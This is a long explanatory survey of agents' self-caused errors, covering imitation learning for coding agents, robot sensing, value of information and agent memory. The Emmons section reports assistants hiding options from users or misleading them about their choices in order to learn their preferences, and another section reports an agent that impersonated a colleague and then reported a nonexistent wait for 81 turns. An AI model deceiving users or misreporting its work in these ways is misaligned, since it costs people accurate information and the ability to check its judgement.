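An early mistake by a language-model agent stays in its context and can affect everything it does later, even apart from self-conditioning. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) adapted DAgger to agents that fix software in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The students were two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was a larger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. The students trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that show whether a fix works.

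At every turn, the teacher writes the action it would take, such as a command or an edit. The system carries out the teacher's action with probability β and the student's otherwise. The student then trains to reproduce the teacher's action, regardless of which one was carried out. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks, with β at 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. In a second version, modelled on the AggreVaTe algorithm, the student takes up to the first 40 turns and the teacher finishes the task. Both versions discard runs that end without a valid submission.

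Li and colleagues compared these with three other ways to train the same students:

- Supervised fine-tuning is plain cloning, here on 684 teacher runs whose fixes passed the tests.
- GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded fixes for passing the tests. It used only 293 tasks, so the comparison with it is weak.
- In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. Training makes tokens that the teacher finds unlikely less probable.

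The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose descriptions and tests people have checked. The software for 34 of them would not build, so the figures cover 466:

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
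| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The 8B student also beat the published score of an older 32-billion-parameter agent (20.6%), but not those of two newer ones (34.4% and 36.6%). Those systems differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method.

The smaller DAgger-style student solved 18 more tasks than its counterpart trained with on-policy distillation, and the larger solved 17 more. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of each difference would be nearly three percentage points, so neither lead is decisive alone. The DAgger-style students also solved more of the 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, with 17% against 16% and 19% against 16%.

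On-policy distillation has the advantage that every situation in its data comes from the student's own behaviour. But a weak student soon gets into unproductive situations, so the teacher ends up scoring runs that are already failing. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger-style 4B student solved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and the distilled one solved 13%. The two methods differ both in who acts and in what the student learns from, so the experiment doesn't show which difference produced DAgger's higher score. Distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the owners of closed models may not provide, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's written actions.

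To measure the shift, Li and colleagues ran the 4B student alone on 100 SWE-Gym tasks and compared its token probabilities with the teacher's in the contexts it reached. They used the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and rises as the student puts more probability on tokens that have low probability under the teacher. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both teacher-and-student mixtures, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

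The cloned student may have drifted into contexts that its training did not cover, which would explain the late rise. But the measurement also includes ordinary copying errors. Separating the two effects would require repeating the measurement in contexts that the teacher reached.

The data were also less like the student's own behaviour than one would expect from DAgger. With β at 0.6, the chance that the student takes all five turns in a given run of five is only 1%. DAgger's guarantee requires the teacher's share to shrink towards zero, so it does not cover this schedule. The good results suggest that a student can benefit from fairly short departures from the teacher's path, but they don't show whether it can recover from a long series of its own mistakes.

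Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the 4B students' failures. Among submitted fixes that didn't solve the task, 15.9% had syntax or runtime errors after DAgger-style training, compared with 20.3% after supervised fine-tuning. When the distilled student failed to submit anything, Claude attributed the failure to repetitive loops 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the DAgger-style student. But each of these two students failed to submit on no more than about ten tasks, so the difference is between about three tasks for the distilled student and about two for the DAgger-style student.

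### Whether robots should look less often

Many robots that learn by imitation predict a series of actions and carry out several before they look again. Engineers call this open-loop execution. It slows the robot's reactions but often improves results. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* and found that a different cause usually mattered more.

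Most such policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, whereas a human demonstrator remembers more. Suppose a demonstrator pauses for 20 frames before picking something up. In 19 of them, the next action is to stay still, and two frames don't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy that takes the most likely action will never move, much like the car that keeps braking. The robot can get past the pause if its policy commits to a longer series of actions.

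To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained robots to attach a table leg in simulation. Robots trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out several actions before looking again. Robots trained on demonstrations from a scripted expert that used only the current and previous frames did best when they looked after every action. When the researchers added hidden pauses and counts to the script, looking less often helped again. They found the same difference between human and scripted experts in three other simulated tasks.

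They then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With 100 demonstrations, even the robot that copied the simple scripted expert did best with four actions between observations, which supports the usual explanation when data are scarce. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best interval only slightly. Three rounds of expert takeover, with 40 corrections each, shifted it slightly for the simple expert and not noticeably for the expert with pauses. The corrections fixed missed insertions but included the same hidden pauses, so the robot still hesitated.

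They made these interventions on only one task. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found instead that open-loop execution helped even when the robot could observe everything the expert used. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier robot had too little data. They also note that its expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that dropping the failed demonstrations may have made the remaining ones depend on hidden information.

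Their own remedy is to let the policy see more of the past. They tested it on a real two-armed robot with two tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Each figure is the success rate in 20 trials:

| Task | Frames the policy sees | 2 actions between looks | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
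| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With eight frames, the robot did best when it looked most often. Its best results with eight frames beat its best with two by only three trials on the pill task and one on the paper task, so the change in the best interval between looks is clearer than the gain in success.

A longer history also gives a policy more past behaviour to copy, and learning from it takes more data. With 12 frames, the best success rate on each real task fell to 75%. In the simulated table task with 200 scripted demonstrations that included pauses, long-history policies still did poorly when they received observations very often. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-history policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

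## Choosing actions for what they reveal and what they hide

The robot that tipped a pill out of a bottle did best when it saw more frames and looked often, but it never moved to see better, as many tasks require. A kitchen robot may have to shift a bowl to find a knife, and a doctor may order a scan before choosing a treatment. An agent that can estimate what it will learn from an action can choose such actions sensibly. It can also work out how much it would lose by taking an action that damages its later view.

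### Deciding where to look

Roboticists call choosing actions for what they reveal "active perception". In 1988 Ruzena Bajcsy described it as a problem of controlling how an agent gathers data, where each choice depends on how the agent has interpreted the data so far. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, add that an active perceiver must know why it wants to sense something, and then control at least one of what, how, when and where it senses. A security camera that sweeps a car park on a fixed schedule doesn't meet this definition, even though it moves.

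Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to make a Greek salad but can't see a knife because it is behind a bowl. Suppose the robot has an image filter that recognises knives with 90% success. That might be good enough for searching a photo library, but a robot that trusted the filter would act on the wrong object one time in ten. They suggest using the filter to decide where to look more closely.

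The basic procedure has four steps:

1. List the views available and, for each one, what it might show and how likely that is.
2. For each possible result, find the best next action and its payoff. The average of these payoffs, minus the payoff of the best action without looking, is the value of information.
3. Subtract what the look costs in time, effort or risk.
4. Take the view with the highest net value, if that is above zero, then update on the result and start again.

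Sometimes the robot does better to look first in a less likely place that is quicker to check. Suppose the knife has a 70% chance of being in a drawer and a 30% chance of being behind the bowl. Opening the drawer takes six seconds and moving the bowl takes two. Trying the bowl first takes 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.2 seconds on average, compared with 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6 seconds for trying the drawer first.

### The tiger problem

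Kaelbling and colleagues use a standard puzzle to show how an agent should weigh the benefit of information against the penalty for gathering it. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agent plays only once and has the option of opening neither door, which scores 0.

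With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. After one report, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After two reports that agree, it is 0.7225 ÷ (0.7225 + 0.0225) = 97% sure, and opening is worth about +6.7.

This exposes a weakness in the four-step procedure. A single report never makes it worthwhile to open a door, so an agent that thinks only one report ahead will put the value of listening at zero and walk away. But two reports agree 74.5% of the time, and opening a door when they agree is worth 6.7 on average. Two reports are therefore worth 0.745 × 6.7 ≈ 5, which exceeds the penalty of 2 for listening twice. An agent that judges each look separately can turn down a series of looks that would be worthwhile together.

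The best plan is to listen until one side has three more reports than the other. This takes 4.2 reports on average, leaves the agent 99.5% sure, and gives an expected reward of 5.16 after subtracting the penalty for listening. Stopping at a lead of two gives 3.99, and waiting for a lead of four gives 4.19. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, a new game starts after each door and later rewards count for less. Listening then also delays the next reward, and the best lead is two.

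### What it is worth to keep a sensor working

Now suppose the room is cold and the agent must immediately switch on one of two heaters. The noisy heater is free, but its fan makes every later report no more informative than a coin toss. The quiet one doesn't affect the reports. The table shows the most the agent should pay for the quiet heater, depending on what it has already heard. The values are rounded and leave out money already spent on listening.

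| Reports so far | Value with the quiet heater | Value with the noisy heater | Most the agent should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 0 | 5.16 |
| One | 6.16 | 0 | 6.16 |
| Two that agree | 7.84 | 6.68 | 1.17 |
| Three that agree | 9.40 | 9.40 | 0 |

So the same self-blinding action can be harmful at one moment and harmless a few steps later. An agent that can postpone the noise until it has finished listening should do so. The harm also depends on what the agent can do if it knows nothing. If it had to open one of the doors instead of walking away, the quiet heater would be worth about 50 at the start.

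Partial damage can be nearly as bad as total damage. If the fan only reduced the accuracy of each report from 85% to 75%, the value of the game would fall from 5.16 to 0.85. At 65%, the agent would do best to walk away. Kaelbling and colleagues do not let the agent walk away, so in their version an agent with 65% accuracy has to wait for a lead of five reports instead of two.

### One action that steers and probes

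A single action often both pursues a goal and gathers information. The control theorist Feldbaum studied this problem around 1960 and named it dual control. A controller that doesn't fully know how a system behaves has to probe the system as well as direct it towards a goal. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts this with adaptive control, which learns only from past observations. A dual controller also accounts for how its present action will affect its later observations.

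Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example with numbers. Picture a vehicle on a straight road with a beacon at position 0. Its position sensor gets less accurate away from the beacon, so that at position x the noise has a variance of 1 + x². After a move, and before the next reading, the vehicle's uncertainty about its position has a variance of 2. The two moves below differ only in where they take it:

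| Expected position | Noise variance | Uncertainty after the reading | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 nats |
| 2 | 5 | 1.43 | 0.17 nats |

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The figures are approximate because they use the noise at the vehicle's expected position. If the vehicle goes to position 2 for an errand, it gives up about two thirds of the information it could have had.

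If the noise were the same everywhere, both moves would leave the vehicle equally uncertain. It could then use a much simpler method called certainty equivalence, acting as if its best estimate were the truth. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that for linear systems with quadratic costs, this method is optimal when actions can't affect the accuracy of later estimates. They also believed it was optimal only in that case, but Corva notes that Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample. The seller stuck at a price of 1 used certainty equivalence in a problem where it doesn't work, because the price determined how much each customer's response revealed.

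Most dual control problems can't be solved exactly in practice, so engineers use approximations. A common one scores each action on how well it serves the goal and adds a bonus for the information the action is expected to provide. The bonus must be large enough that the vehicle goes near the beacon, but small enough that it eventually leaves.

### The dark-room objection

One family of theories tries to derive the goal and the bonus from a single quantity. Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model gave to what it senses. Critics object that such an agent should find a dark room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Peter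 Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated this objection.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply, which is that surprise depends on the agent's model, including the kind of life the agent expects to lead. Suppose an animal expects to spend 1% of its time in the dark and the rest divided equally among ten lit scenes. Darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 nats and each lit scene only 2.3, even though the lit world changes more. For a bat, which expects to spend much of its time in the dark, darkness might be less surprising than light.

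The reply answers the objection by putting the agent's preferences into its expectations. But if the agent revises those expectations from experience, it will come to expect darkness after long enough in the dark, which is a self-confirming loop. The builder therefore has to keep what the agent prefers separate from what it learns. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent had no such preferences, and it used the delusion box to feed itself something easy to predict.

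To explain why an agent would explore, Friston's later work has agents minimise "expected free energy", a score that is lower the more a plan is expected to yield preferred observations and information. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes this as an elegant solution to the dark-room problem. But Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that in linear systems with constant noise and ordinary controls, the information term is the same for every plan, so it has no effect on what the agent does. Corva's vehicle has a reason to seek information only because its sensor works better in some places than in others.

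### Why free information can't hurt an agent on its own

Extra information never lowers the expected utility of a single agent that maximises it, provided the information is free. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after a proof that I. J. Good published in 1967, although Janina Hosiasson had proved the central result in 1931.

The proof is short. Let a stand for an action and o for something the agent might observe. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each observation, and an agent that doesn't look has to pick one action for all of them:

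Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ EU(a | o) ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(o) × EU(a | o)

The action that is best without looking is still available after every observation, so the agent's choice after looking is at least as good in each case, and therefore on average. Looking adds no value when no observation would change the action, which is why a single free report is worth nothing in the tiger problem. This result holds only on average, so a particular report can still mislead the agent.

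Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, list what the proof takes for granted:

- Looking costs nothing, including time and missed opportunities.
- Looking does not affect anything that the payoffs depend on.
- The agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The proof also requires the possible observations to be distinct, so that exactly one of them occurs and the agent knows which. Ahmed and Salow give an example where this fails. A clock's only hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one step. One bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is an odd number, and another does the same for even numbers. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. She picks the losing bet at every other position too, so she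 would do better not to look.

The example works only if she can't tell exactly what she has learned. If she knew that her evidence was "52 to 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be unsure of their own evidence in this way. A machine that stores its exact sensor reading and knows how the sensor produces it would not have this problem.

Other counterexamples drop the assumption that looking changes only what the agent knows. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Learning the villain's name beforehand costs no money, but a rational reader can decline to learn it because it would spoil the novel and make the biography the better choice.

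### Measurements that disturb the object

Physical measurements often break the same assumption. Suppose someone puts a thermometer at 20°C into 50 grams of tea at 80°C. If the thermometer absorbs as much heat as 5 grams of water, both settle at about 74.5°C. The reading matches the tea's current temperature but is 5.5 degrees below its original temperature. Someone who remembers putting the thermometer in and knows how it affects the tea can work back to 80°C.

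Calculation can't undo some of the changes an agent makes. Striking a match shows whether it works but uses it up, so the test helps a camper only if there are other matches to learn about. In 1971 Barrow and Popplestone proposed that a robot could prod an object to measure its distance and find holes. The prod may also move the object, which makes the robot's earlier measurements of its position out of date.

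### A robot arm that blocks its own camera

A robot can also lose sight of an object without touching it. When an arm reaches for something on a table, it often moves between the camera and the target, so the robot sees worst just when it needs the most precision. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation*, dealt with this by giving the camera to the robot's second arm. They tested five arrangements on nine small objects, such as a bolt, a pen cap and a peanut, with 50 attempts per object:

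| Where the camera is | Successful grasps | Average error when the gripper closes |
|---|---|---|
| On the wrist of the grasping arm | 52% | 18.3 mm |
| Fixed in the workspace | 64% | 12.7 mm |
| On the second arm, which stays still | 70% | 11.4 mm |
| On the second arm, which moves only after a severe blockage | 76% | 10.4 mm |
| On the second arm, which actively chooses its views | 94% | 6.6 mm |

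In the last arrangement, the camera first views the gripper and the object from the side and then from the front. A depth camera measures sideways distances more accurately than depth at close range, so two views at right angles cover each direction in which the gripper could be off. The grasping arm then approaches, but it stops if the system's confidence that it can see the gripper and the target stays below 0.6 for 15 control cycles, about three quarters of a second. The other arm then tries several viewpoints, and the system scores each one on the confidence of the detections, the apparent size of the objects, the quality of the depth data and how steady the detections are. The grasping arm starts again only after confidence has stayed at 0.8 or more for five cycles. If this doesn't happen within ten seconds, both arms halt.

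Hu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. Removing the search for a new viewpoint reduced success the most, from 94% to 72%. Success was 86% when the grasping arm kept moving despite uncertain detections. Another part measures the gap between gripper and target within a single image, instead of locating each one separately. Removing it more than doubled the average error, to 14.5 mm, and reduced success to 76%.

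The 18-point gap between the last two rows is too large to be due to chance, given 450 attempts per arrangement. But the active camera also worked from only 23 cm away, so part of its advantage over the fixed camera may come from being closer. The comparison with the wrist camera is less controlled, because that setup differed in other ways. The remaining failures occurred when the grasping arm got ahead of the camera, when the second arm couldn't reach a good viewpoint, and when shiny metal disrupted the depth sensor's readings. All the targets were stationary objects on a table.

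Moving the camera can also help when something other than the robot blocks the view. In *Recovering the View* (2026), a robot that learned to move its camera arm succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with such obstructions, compared with 13 for the best alternative.

### When one observation is worse than another

To say that an action has damaged an agent's evidence, one needs a way to rank observations. Accuracy alone won't do, because a sensor can be accurate about things that don't matter for the decision. The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard answer. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three conditions, each of which holds whenever the others do:

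- Adding noise to the first observation can produce the second, without any knowledge of the true state.
- Any strategy that is possible with the second observation is also possible with the first.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and payoffs, finds the first at least as useful as the second.

For example, randomly reversing two out of every seven of the 85% accurate reports in the tiger problem turns them into 65% accurate reports. So no Bayesian agent in any version of the problem would prefer the 65% reports. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved the full equivalence only for two possible states, and the general theorem followed in 1953.

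Many pairs of observations can't be ranked this way. Suppose one microphone picks up a growl half the time when the tiger is on the left and never when it is on the right, and another does the reverse. Neither signal is a noisier version of the other. An agent that can open only the left door needs to know when the tiger is on the right, so it wants the second microphone, while an agent that can open only the right door wants the first. An action that swaps one microphone for the other can therefore help or harm the agent, depending on what the agent needs to decide.

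### When one party controls what another sees

Emmons and colleagues use Blackwell's order to define observation interference, where an AI assistant gives a human a less informative signal than an otherwise equivalent action would have given. The noisy heater would count as interference if an assistant chose it for someone else when the quiet one was otherwise equivalent. They find three situations in which even an assistant that shares the human's goals has a reason to interfere, although free information shouldn't hurt her.

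The assistant may know something that it can't say. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant can see which ones are compatible with her other software, but she can't, and it can influence her choice only by removing entries from the list. If two of the six versions are compatible, she has a one in three chance of picking a compatible one from the full list, but she is certain to pick one if the assistant hides the four incompatible ones.

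The assistant may also be trying to learn what the user prefers. In one example, a user chooses between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. If it makes one of the first two look like a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice which type she prefers. This misleads her about her current options, but the assistant will use what it learns on her behalf.

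The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual page would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a summary would tell her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when the options are close in value. With the summary, she knows the better setting is worth 4 on average and the other 0, so she picks correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and her overall average is 3.86. The gain from using the summary is under 2%, and it depends on this model of human error.

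The first of these cases is consistent with Good's theorem if one considers the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action, even though the user seems to do better with less information. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list tells her which versions are compatible, and the full list would not. Emmons and colleagues therefore define a second kind of interference, in which the assistant's whole policy gives the human less information than an otherwise equivalent policy would. They prove that some optimal pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the human, always avoids this kind of interference. The main idea of the proof is that the assistant can switch to the more informative policy, and the human can add the noise herself if she needs it.

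The result assumes that the human plays her part in that best pair. In the example with the two computers, she would have to pick the first machine as a code for preferring graphics processors, even if she would rather have the second. Few people would do that without agreeing on it first. If she picks the machine she likes better, the best assistant interferes, even when one judges its whole policy. If the two can communicate freely in both directions, interference is unnecessary in these first two cases, but in practice messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

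To compare the benefits and drawbacks of hiding options, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number for every product, the assistant sees the second for some of them, and the assistant can hide products from her. When the assistant sees the second number for two products, a user who picks almost at random gets about 1.00 if the assistant hides nothing and 1.21 if it hides all but its favourite. A user who always picks the product that looks best to her gets 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding four products would make her worse off. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding anything reduced the payoff.

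An assistant that hides information may therefore still be helping its user, but how much it should hide depends on its estimate of her competence. If it underestimates her, it will take away choices she would have made well, and she won't see the options that could reveal its mistake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In the software example, the assistant could tell her that it has removed four incompatible versions and include a button to show them, so that she can check its judgement.

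## Stopping a language-model agent from repeating its own recorded errors

A language-model agent changes what it will later see, because whatever it writes joins the text it reads before its next step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its only reason to think Alex had the question was its own reports.

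They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of those runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent's mistaken text can therefore persist despite contrary evidence, either in the context of a single session or in a memory kept between sessions.

### Errors within one session

A language model tends to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning and use a very simple task to isolate it. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

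Each turn is scored against the model's own previous total, so an error on one turn does not automatically make the next turn wrong. If the total should be 145 but the model wrote 140, and the next word is worth 12, an answer of 152 counts as correct. Inherited wrong totals therefore cannot explain a fall in accuracy from turn to turn.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. If a model stayed 99% accurate on every turn, half of its runs would still have no errors after 69 turns. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

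Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were all the same length, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

Even after a history with no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors rose. Length affected larger models much less, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But injected errors still made them less accurate, and the effect of these errors tended to grow with model size.

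A likely explanation is that a model trained to predict text continues the pattern in front of it. If a page of sums contains many mistakes, the next sum is probably wrong too, and a larger model may be better at picking up this pattern. That inference is sound when the model is predicting someone else's page, but here its job is to get the next sum right. Repeating its own errors in this way is similar to the mistake of treating one's own actions as evidence.

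Edited histories also help to estimate how much self-conditioning matters in a long session. Suppose a model errs on 3% of turns after a clean history and on 23% when half of the history is wrong, with a straight line in between. If s is the long-run share of wrong answers, then:

s = 0.03 + 0.4s

This gives s = 5%, so keeping the history clean would prevent two in five errors. If the half-wrong history raised the error rate to 48%, the share would reach about 16% after 1,000 turns and keep rising towards 30%.

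### What reduces self-conditioning

Models trained to reason before they answer were largely unaffected by earlier errors in their history. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their history was full of wrong answers or correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The system also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the model start each turn fresh. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

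Instructions to recheck the whole total on every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the check.

Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and models lasted longer when they were shown fewer turns. But this task suits that remedy unusually well because the model needs only the last total, whereas an agent repairing software may need information at turn 80 that it read at turn 3.

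Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025 and note that further training might change the results, so a builder should repeat the test on the model in use. To look for a similar effect in more realistic work, they also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general assistant tasks). Nobody reran the failed tasks with the earlier errors removed to test whether self-conditioning caused the failures.

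### Agents that follow stored examples

A new session starts with a clean context, but many agents save past work and load it later. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The paper calls this experience-following.

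Experience-following helps if the stored output was right. If it was wrong, the agent may copy the mistake and then save the result as another example, which they call error propagation. They compared four rules for what to save, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table gives success rates:

| What the agent adds to its memory | Querying hospital records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
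|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose output passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The strict check did best in all three cases, and for hospital records it kept fewer than half as many examples as saving everything did (1,012 against 2,411). Having a language model approve examples helped a great deal with hospital records but made the driving agent do worse than it did with no new examples. The strict check used correct answers that a working agent would not have, so its results show the value of good outside feedback rather than what an agent can achieve by grading itself.

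### Why a deleted rule can come back

Many agents also save rules they infer from their work. Suppose a shopping agent writes the rule "choose the cheapest result" and follows it for 20 tasks before someone deletes it. The records of those tasks still show the agent choosing the cheapest result, sometimes successfully. A model that later searches these records for lessons may write the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

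The chance that a new rule brings back an old fault depends on three probabilities. Suppose 60% of new rules draw on at least one run affected by the fault, 30% of those rules repeat it, and a reviewer approves half of the faulty rules. Then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% of new rules bring the fault back. Excluding the affected runs when writing new rules would keep the fault from returning this way, but whatever else could be learned from those runs would be lost.

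The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. Harder tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on how to repair what was derived from a bad memory.

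Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose keeping the raw records of past runs and discarding the inferred rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, suggest an overall plan or warn about past failures. A selection rule learned from earlier outcomes chooses among these options for each task. When the task ends, the agent saves the run and deletes the guidance.

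They tested this on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of school science experiments in text, with three language models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before a final test on new tasks. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of benchmark and model:

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Inferred rules | 49.0% |
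| Rules and raw runs | 49.3% |
| Raw runs | 53.5% |
| Raw runs, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

The agent in the bottom row also learns when to ask for guidance, so comparing that row with the one above doesn't isolate the effect of saving guidance. A closer test changed only whether the agent saved the guidance for later tasks. With Llama 4 Scout, success on household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it, below the 29.3% the model achieved with no memory. On shopping tasks, success was 46.3% with discarding and 34.0% with saving. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping tasks from discarding.

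These results favour temporary rules, but they don't show that errors feeding back into the agent's later evidence caused the losses, because an agent that reuses a bad rule directly will also do worse. Making rules temporary prevents this direct reuse, but the rules can still influence later tasks through the runs they shaped.

### Lessons drawn from chance

An agent can infer a bad rule from a run in which it did nothing wrong. A tool that works 85% of the time fails about once in seven runs. If the agent records "use the other tool" after one such failure, it has based a rule on bad luck, which is a written form of the hot stove effect. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how often such a lesson changes the next decision.

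The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds. In each, an agent regularly did a task, such as exporting data, with one of two tools that cost the same. A log gave the results of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. In one sample world, the better tool succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure by the better tool would hardly matter there, since it would lower the tool's estimated success rate, calculated from a uniform prior, from 83.9% to 83.5%.

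Each trial had three steps:

1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned a success or a temporary failure.
2. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has separate instructions for successes and failures.
3. A new session of the same model chose which tool to use first in the next run. It saw the log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory.

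The memory item could be the lesson, a lesson written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. When the lesson came from the run the model had just read about, it added no new observations about the tools. Nakayashiki published the plan before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 answers from 11 models in October 2026.

After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. With an irrelevant fact in its place the figure was 0.4%, and it was also 0.4% with a lesson written from a success. The average hides large differences between models. The last two columns show the effect of changes to the writing instructions:

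| Model | Irrelevant fact | Standard lesson | One instruction for both outcomes | With a note on judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
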